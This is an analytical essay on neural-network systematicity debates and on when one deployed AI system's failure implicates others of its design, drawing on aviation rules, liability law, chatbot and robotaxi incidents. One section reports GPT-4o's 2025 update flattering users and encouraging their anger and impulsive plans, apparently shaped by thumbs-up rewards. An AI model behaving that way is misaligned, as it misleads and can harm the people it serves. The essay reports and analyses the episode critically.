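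Lake and Baroni then proposed their own repair in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They gave a transformer practice at learning many small artificial languages. In each language, four words stood for coloured discs and three stood for operations on them, such as repeating a disc three times. The network read some examples and a new phrase, and had to produce the right row of discs. One colour word appeared only by itself in the examples, like "jump" in SCAN. The network's weights were fixed at test time, so it had to work out each new language from the examples it was given.

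They reported that their best version was perfectly systematic and concluded that they had answered Fodor and Pylyshyn. Their conclusion implied that the network would also succeed on phrases and operations they had not tried.

### What happened when others tried new phrases

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version that Lake and Baroni released. They kept the same three operations and the same kind of examples, but generated 100 new phrases at random and tried each with every assignment of words to colours. The network got 51 phrases right under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

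They looked closely at one phrase that differs only slightly from one Lake and Baroni had used. In English, with red as a familiar colour and blue as the new one, it is "red surround blue after blue thrice". "Red surround blue" means red, blue, red, and "blue thrice" means three blues. "After" swaps the two parts, so the answer is blue, blue, blue, red, blue, red. The network got this right for 46% of the assignments with the examples in their original order, and for 64% with the examples in random order, a change Lake had suggested. Accuracy also depended on the new colour. In the original order, it was 62% for green and 16% for yellow.

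A second set of tests changed the operations. In training, the network had seen only operations that produce between two and eight discs. It could not learn from examples an operation that repeats a disc nine times, or even one that produces a single disc. It also failed to copy answers of one or nine discs that were already in its input.

Most of these results come from one trained model, so they are weak evidence about other models trained in the same way, and weaker still about neural networks in general. Goodale and Mascarenhas partly addressed this by training several new models with different mixtures of lengths. One showed the same pattern as the original. Another, trained on operations of every length from two to eight except four, could not reliably handle length four. This makes it unlikely that the failure to extend the rule was an accident of the released model. But the new models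 still used Lake and Baroni's method and type of task, and Goodale and Mascarenhas did not measure how much the results vary between seeds.

They also did not test people on the new phrases. They strongly expect that people would do better, which is hard to doubt for the missing four but less obvious for the long phrases, where people make mistakes too.

Their evidence is strong enough to reject the claim that this network is perfectly systematic. But they also conclude that a far larger class, current networks with generic architectures, does not behave systematically. Their only other evidence about behaviour comes from one commercial model from 2023, GPT-4, which got 58% on Lake and Baroni's task.

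### Which repairs made progress?

Judged by Lakatos's rule, the repairs in the two disputes have mixed records:

| Repair | What it predicted beyond the original objection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading verbs one sound at a time (Kirov and Cotterell) | People's preferences for the past tenses of invented verbs | Agreement varied with the seed and was worse than that of an older model with rules |
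| Better basic settings (Csordás and colleagues) | The same few changes should help on several different tests | They did, on five sets of data |
| Practice at learning small languages (Lake and Baroni) | Success on other phrases and operations of the same kind | Right every time on about half of the new phrases, and unable to learn operations outside the practised lengths |
| Further training on human answers (Lake and Baroni) | Nothing | The network imitated people well on the task it had practised |

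The last row refers to another version of Lake and Baroni's network, which they trained partly on human volunteers' answers. It reproduced people's answers, including some of their typical mistakes, but Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that this is not surprising, because the training data included volunteers' answers to the same kind of task. To test whether the network had learned to think like a person, researchers would need a task for which it had seen no human answers.

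On the first question about systematicity, the record is no reason to give up on neural networks. Researchers have traced several failures to particular causes, and some of their fixes worked on more than the test that prompted them. The networks have made much less progress on the second question. Russin and colleagues describe two ways to make networks systematic: building the right bias into the architecture and training networks to learn. The first can explain why a mind is systematic, but only by assuming a structure that serves some of the functions of symbols, as Paul Smolensky proposed in the 1980s. The second would explain it if such training made nearly every network systematic, regardless of the seed and the details of the examples. Lake and Baroni's method does not meet that standard, since leaving out a single length was enough to create a gap.

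## When a deployed system fails, what follows for others of the same design?

When a system fails in use, its owner or a regulator may have only days to decide what to do about the others like it, whereas researchers can spend decades deciding whether to give up on a design. If they stop them all, people may lose something that works, but if they don't, the harm may happen again. Engineers and courts faced this choice with aircraft and cars long before AI, and they have rules for when a fault in one product counts against its whole type.

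### One aircraft or the whole type

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves designs and individual aircraft separately. According to the National Academies, a type certificate approves a design, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that a particular aircraft matches an approved design and is safe to operate.

When an aircraft turns out to be unsafe, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding rule for all products of that type. Under section 39.5 of the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), it does so when it finds that two conditions hold:

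- An unsafe condition exists in the product.
- Other products with that type design are likely to have the same condition or to develop it.

If a mechanic cracks a wing by dropping a tool on it, only the first condition holds, but if the wing cracks because the design made it too thin, both conditions hold. The two cracks may be equally dangerous, so the FAA needs at least a good idea of the cause before it can extend the finding to other aircraft. Similarly, FAA rules from 2014 don't require manufacturers to report failures that they determine came from improper maintenance or use.

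American product liability law, under which injured people can sue manufacturers, also separates the unit from the type. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of that law, which has influenced many courts, describes these two kinds of defect:

- Manufacturing defect: the product departs from its intended design, even if the manufacturer took all possible care.
- Design defect: a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and the product is not reasonably safe without it.

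A bottle that bursts because of a flaw in its glass has a manufacturing defect. If every bottle of that model is prone to burst, an injured customer can claim a design defect, but has to show that the company could reasonably have designed the bottle differently. Some states use other tests, such as whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Asking for an alternative is useful outside the courts too, because every design causes some harm, and a critic who can't name a better one hasn't yet given a reason to abandon it.

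### How many failures make a defect?

People often have to decide what to do about a failure before anyone knows its cause. A federal appeals court faced this problem in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (Leventhal, 1975). General Motors had sold about 200,000 pickup trucks with a certain type of wheel, and some of the wheels had broken. The government wanted the company to notify the owners of a defect. The government had sworn statements from 160 owners, who reported 436 failures, and a statistician estimated that it could have collected reports of 1,503 failures.

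The government argued that a large number of failures proves a defect, whatever caused them. General Motors blamed owners for overloading their trucks, and argued that only failures in trucks used within the limits in the owner's manual should count. The court rejected both positions. It held that a part is defective if it has a significant number of failures in normal operation, which includes reasonably foreseeable misuse. Failures from ordinary ageing and wear don't count.

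A "significant" number of failures can be a very small share of the parts in use. The trucks had about 810,000 of these wheels, so 1,503 failures would be under 0.2% of them, and the court still considered the number significant. Judge Leventhal wrote that whether a number is significant depends on the part's failure rate, the failure rates of comparable parts and the part's importance to safety. Critics who count an AI design's failures often leave out the second factor, the comparison with similar designs.

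For a part meant to last as long as the vehicle, the government has to show enough failures but doesn't have to prove their cause. The manufacturer must then prove that the failures came from misuse it could not have foreseen. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987) describes this as a presumption of a defect in the whole class, which the manufacturer can rebut. In 1975, an appeals court gave General Motors the chance to prove misuse at trial. It overturned a ruling against the company because some owners had loaded their trucks far beyond the rated weight, one of them to 9,700 pounds.

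Leventhal also noted that the same part can be defective in one use and not in another. Police officers drive their cars harder than families do, so a part that fails in police cars may not justify a warning to every owner.

### Where AI strains these rules

A factory can make one bad wheel among thousands of good ones, but every copy of an AI model has the same weights, so a fault in the weights is present in all of them. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, estimated in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that 100% of its recalled driving systems had the defect. That figure includes every car whose software would misbehave in the wrong circumstances, whether or not it had already done so. How often a car met those circumstances depended on where it drove.

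An engineer who finds the fault in one copy of a system doesn't have to inspect the others, provided that they run with the same settings. Repairing the copies is also faster than replacing physical parts. General Motors offered in October 1969 to replace wheels on trucks with campers or other special bodies, and had replaced about 66,270 by May 1974. Waymo updated every affected vehicle in two weeks, though a bad update can spread just as quickly.

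The boundaries of a type are less stable for AI systems, however. An aircraft's type certificate identifies its design, but an AI product's name can cover many configurations. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) therefore defines the recalled product as 1,212 driving systems with software older than the 7 November 2024 release. For a later recall over flooded roads, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) sets the scope by the software on each vehicle and whether the vehicle could drive without a person.

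The distinction between manufacturing and design defects is also harder to apply to AI models. Engineers choose the training recipe but don't write the weights by hand, and the finished model may do things its developer explicitly tried to prevent. Such behavior departs from what the developer intended, as with a manufacturing defect, but every copy has the same fault, as with a design defect. When deciding what to do about other copies, it matters more that they share the fault than that the developer didn't intend it.

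### A flattering chatbot

GPT-4o showed a fault of this kind in 2025. On 25 April OpenAI finished releasing an update to the model, which ran its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. Researchers call this sycophancy, and OpenAI's guidelines for its models discouraged it. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

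OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several possible causes of the sycophancy seen after a GPT-4o update. The update combined changes that the company had tested separately, including changes to how it used people's feedback, ChatGPT's memory of its users, and fresher data. One of these changes could have caused the problem alone, or several could have together. GPT-4o could also have had the fault before the update, without people noticing.

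The strongest evidence came when OpenAI removed the update and restored the previous version, which it described as more balanced. Both versions were language models with the same name, so neither the architecture nor language models in general can explain the change. The comparison shows that the update made the model more sycophantic, but not which part of the update did so.

OpenAI mainly suspected a new reward signal. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, the developer's software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added scores based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025),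 was similarly that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment. To confirm it, the company would have had to retrain the model without the new signal and compare the results, and its post reports no such experiment. Testing each change separately would not have settled the question either, because each had looked beneficial on its own.

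The update had changed the model's training. Before restoring the old version, OpenAI reduced much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before every conversation. A change at one level can therefore hide a fault that arose at another, and someone who saw only this repair might have concluded that the prompt was at fault.

Other models are more likely to have the same fault if they share its suspected cause. A company that trains its models on people's ratings has good reason to test them for sycophancy, whatever their architecture, because its users may like agreement too. A language model trained without such ratings is much less suspect. The older GPT-4o was probably less sycophantic than the new one, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, so the older version could have had a milder form that nobody noticed.

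The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. Another company can't show that its own model is free of sycophancy by pointing to good scores on tests that don't measure it.

### Three faults in the servers

A few months later, users complained that the answers from Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the first complaints, in early August, looked like the normal variation in feedback. Anthropic denied another possible explanation, that it had lowered the quality of its models to cope with demand. Its engineers eventually found three separate faults, all in the software and servers that ran the models:

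| Fault | Effect | Evidence about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Worse answers from Sonnet 4, with 0.8% of requests affected at first and 16% in the worst hour | The problem grew after a change on 29 August in how the system divided requests among servers |
| A wrong setting on one kind of server | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | It began with a change on 25 August and did not affect Claude on other companies' platforms |
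| An error in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips | The most probable next word sometimes disappeared from the choices | A short program reproduced the error on these chips but gave correct results on ordinary processors |

In the third case, repairing one fault exposed another. When Claude writes, software selects the most probable tokens and then picks one of them at random. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token occasionally went missing, and they added a workaround. They later found that parts of the calculation used numbers with different precision and so gave different results for which token was most probable. In August 2025 they corrected this and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes gave completely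 wrong results.

This error was hard to find because it appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as which operations ran just before it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next. Anthropic's ordinary evaluations missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake.

None of these faults was in the weights, so they are no evidence against Claude's training or the transformer. They do matter for other models that run on the same software. Anthropic confirmed the compiler error in Haiku 3.5 and received complaints consistent with it about Opus 3, a different model. Copies of the same models on Amazon's and Google's platforms did not have the error. The systems at risk were therefore those that shared the serving software, and grouping them by model would have included some sound copies and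 missed some faulty ones.

Anthropic also had a reasonable alternative design. The exact method for finding the most probable tokens had once been too slow, but the engineers found that it no longer was. They switched to it, although it was slightly less efficient.

### Can outsiders rely on a developer's inquiry?

Developers can examine records and weights that nobody else can see, but they also have a motive to blame one update or a server, since admitting that the training method is unsound would hurt the company more. Their explanations are most convincing when others can check them. Anthropic gave the program that reproduced the compiler error to the engineers responsible for the compiler, who could run it themselves. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's explanation in this way without its training data and reward signals.

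Anthropic had to investigate again in spring 2026, when people complained about Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product:

- A lower default setting for how long the model reasons
- A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning
- An instruction to write less

Engineers examined the last change by removing lines from the system prompt to see what each one did. They found a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. People who used the models directly, rather than through Anthropic's products, were not affected.

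Anthropic's internal use and evaluations did not reproduce the complaints at first, so users noticed the problems before the company's tests detected them. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic rejected suggestions that it had not been open about the problems. The company's detailed account makes its explanation more credible, but independent testers with access to old versions could have strengthened it further.

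### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven of its cars drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction near San Francisco. In its report on the June recall, Waymo said that the software had failed to recognise the zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The company stopped freeway rides, updated the software and began to resume the rides on 25 June.

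The problem came back on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", as Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

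TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* lists eight events in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of them. The eleven failures are probably not independent, because cars with the same software that approach the same closure will tend to make the same mistake. The three cars near Burlingame are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

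The recurrence of these events after a fix is more informative than their number. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* notes that the department considered the fact that the November events followed Waymo's corrections. If the June update had removed the cause, such events should have stopped, so either the update was incomplete or there was another cause. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". Nobody outside the company can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many closures its cars handled correctly, but repeated entries after a repair are hard to describe as isolated.

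The responses covered different groups of vehicles:

| Response | What it covered | Reason for the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| June recall | 3,871 fifth-generation driving systems | Only these could drive on freeways without a person |
| California's order | Waymo's driverless cars on California freeways | The failures were on freeways, and the state has no authority elsewhere |
| Waymo's own pause | Paid freeway rides in every city that had them | The company wanted to evaluate the cars' performance in all its markets |
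| November recalls | 4,488 vehicles of the fifth and sixth generations, apparently the whole fleet | Both generations could have the faults |

For legal reasons, California's order applied only within the state. Waymo's software is no safer in other states, so it made sense for the company to stop freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well. The company kept testing on freeways with trained people behind the wheel, who could take over if a car made the same mistake.

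Neither response covered rival companies' cars. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) names Amazon's Zoox and Tesla among Waymo's competitors. Both companies make driverless cars but write their own software, so Waymo's failures are a good reason to test how their cars handle construction zones, but not to ban them.

One of the November recalls concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo's only remedy at first was to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerned officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in May that happened after another vehicle or object briefly blocked the car's view of an officer. Waymo had completed the update for this second problem before it announced the recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

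Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a third problem, in which cars stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and then moved off too early. Federal investigators are now examining whether the update meant to fix this failed, because most of the known violations happened after it. These violations show that the update did not fully fix the problem. To learn whether it helped at all, the investigators would need to know how many stopped buses the cars met before and after it.

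In all these cases, people or temporary signals changed the normal rules of the road. That could point to a weakness in how Waymo's system handles exceptions, or the pattern may only look meaningful in hindsight. To find out, a tester could predict failures in a new situation of this kind, such as a volunteer directing cars at a school fair, and then check whether the system fails more often there than on equally complicated roads where the normal rules apply.

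### A good record on other roads

Waymo's cars have also had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports the company's own estimate of 82% fewer such crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, found a similar 81% reduction in an independent study of about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* adds that the results varied by city and don't apply to all self-driving vehicles.

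These figures come from city streets, so they don't contradict California's decision. A car can be much safer than a human driver in slow city traffic and still be dangerous at speed near construction workers. Waymo's own comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, and the insurers' study did not include highways either. Jacobs's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* notes that half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

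The freeway events also gave California little reason to stop the taxis on city streets, where the evidence in their favour was strong. Raw accident counts would have been misleading there. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year, the Los Angeles Times reports, but the company had put more cars on the road, and the rate per mile was falling.

### Acting on an unlikely defect

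Deciding whether other systems share a defect is different from deciding what to do about them. Let p be the probability that they share it, H the harm it would cause if nobody acted, and C the cost of guarding against it. If guarding prevents all the harm, it is worth the cost on average when:

> p × H > C

Suppose p is 0.1, H is 50 and C is 3. The expected harm is 0.1 × 50 = 5, which is more than 3, so withdrawing the systems is reasonable although they are probably sound. The probability at which action becomes worthwhile is C / H, which here is 0.06. It changes with the stakes:

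| Harm | Cost of guarding | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3 | 0.6% |
| 50 | 3 | 6% |
| 50 | 8 | 16% |
| 5 | 3 | 60% |

Two people who agree that a defect has a probability of 0.1 can still disagree about withdrawal because they disagree about the harm the defect would cause or the downsides of withdrawing. A withdrawal is also not proof of a defect. Anthropic could not reproduce the compiler error on Sonnet 4, but removed the suspect code there anyway as a precaution with little downside. That removal is not evidence that Sonnet 4 had the fault.

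The legal rules handle this difference in various ways. The FAA's rule requires that the unsafe condition be "likely" in other products but gives no number. If "likely" means more probable than not, the rule would not permit a directive in the example, even though acting would be worthwhile. In the General Motors case, the court made it easier to act by presuming a defect after enough failures. Congress had also changed the law in 1974 to let the government order a provisional warning to owners while a manufacturer was still contesting the defect in court.

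The person who makes the decision may not bear all the consequences. Suppose a company would bear only 20 of the 50 units of harm, and the public would bear the rest. The company's own expected loss from keeping the systems running is 0.1 × 20 = 2, less than the 3 it would lose by withdrawing them, so it has a financial reason to keep them running. This is one argument for letting a regulator decide.

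### The cost of stopping a sound system

A low threshold produces many false alarms. If a regulator receives ten unrelated warnings like the one in the example and acts on all of them, it spends 30 and prevents 50 in harm on average. The policy is therefore worthwhile even though about nine of the ten withdrawals will turn out to have been unnecessary. If each withdrawal costs 8 instead of 3, the policy is no longer worthwhile, because the regulator spends 80 to prevent the same amount of harm.

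Any decision to ban a design has to account for the harm from whatever people use instead. By Waymo's estimate, its cars avoided 841 injury crashes over 271.3 million miles, or about 3.1 per million. If people drove ten million of those miles themselves, there would be about 31 more injury crashes. The number would probably be lower, because robotaxis often drive empty between rides and passengers would not replace those miles. Even so, a ban on all Waymo's rides could have led to more injuries than it prevented. Nobody has a comparable estimate for freeways alone.

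A narrower restriction can be better than either full withdrawal or no restriction. In the example, full withdrawal costs 3. If the owner could instead prevent 90% of the expected harm by stopping only the riskiest use, at a cost of 1, the remaining expected harm would be 0.5 and the total would be 1.5. California's order likewise stopped freeway driving but did not restrict the city service.

Investigating first may also be worthwhile, depending on how fast the harm would come. Suppose a reliable test carries a loss of 0.5 and a tenth of the harm would occur while people waited for the result. The expected loss is 0.5 for the test, 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for the harm during the wait, and 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 for withdrawing the systems if they prove defective. The total is 1.3, compared with 3 for immediate withdrawal. If half the harm would occur during the wait, the total rises to 3.3, and stopping the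 systems before testing them is better.

A restriction also needs a condition for ending it. California will lift its order when Waymo shows that its corrections work, and a few trouble-free weeks would not show that if the cars met few closures. Suppose the cars had been entering one in every 200 closed lanes they came to. If the new software made no difference, they would still have about a 5% chance of passing 600 closures without a mistake, since (199/200)⁶⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The closures would also have to differ in location and layout, because sending 600 identical cars past the same cones would mostly repeat one test.
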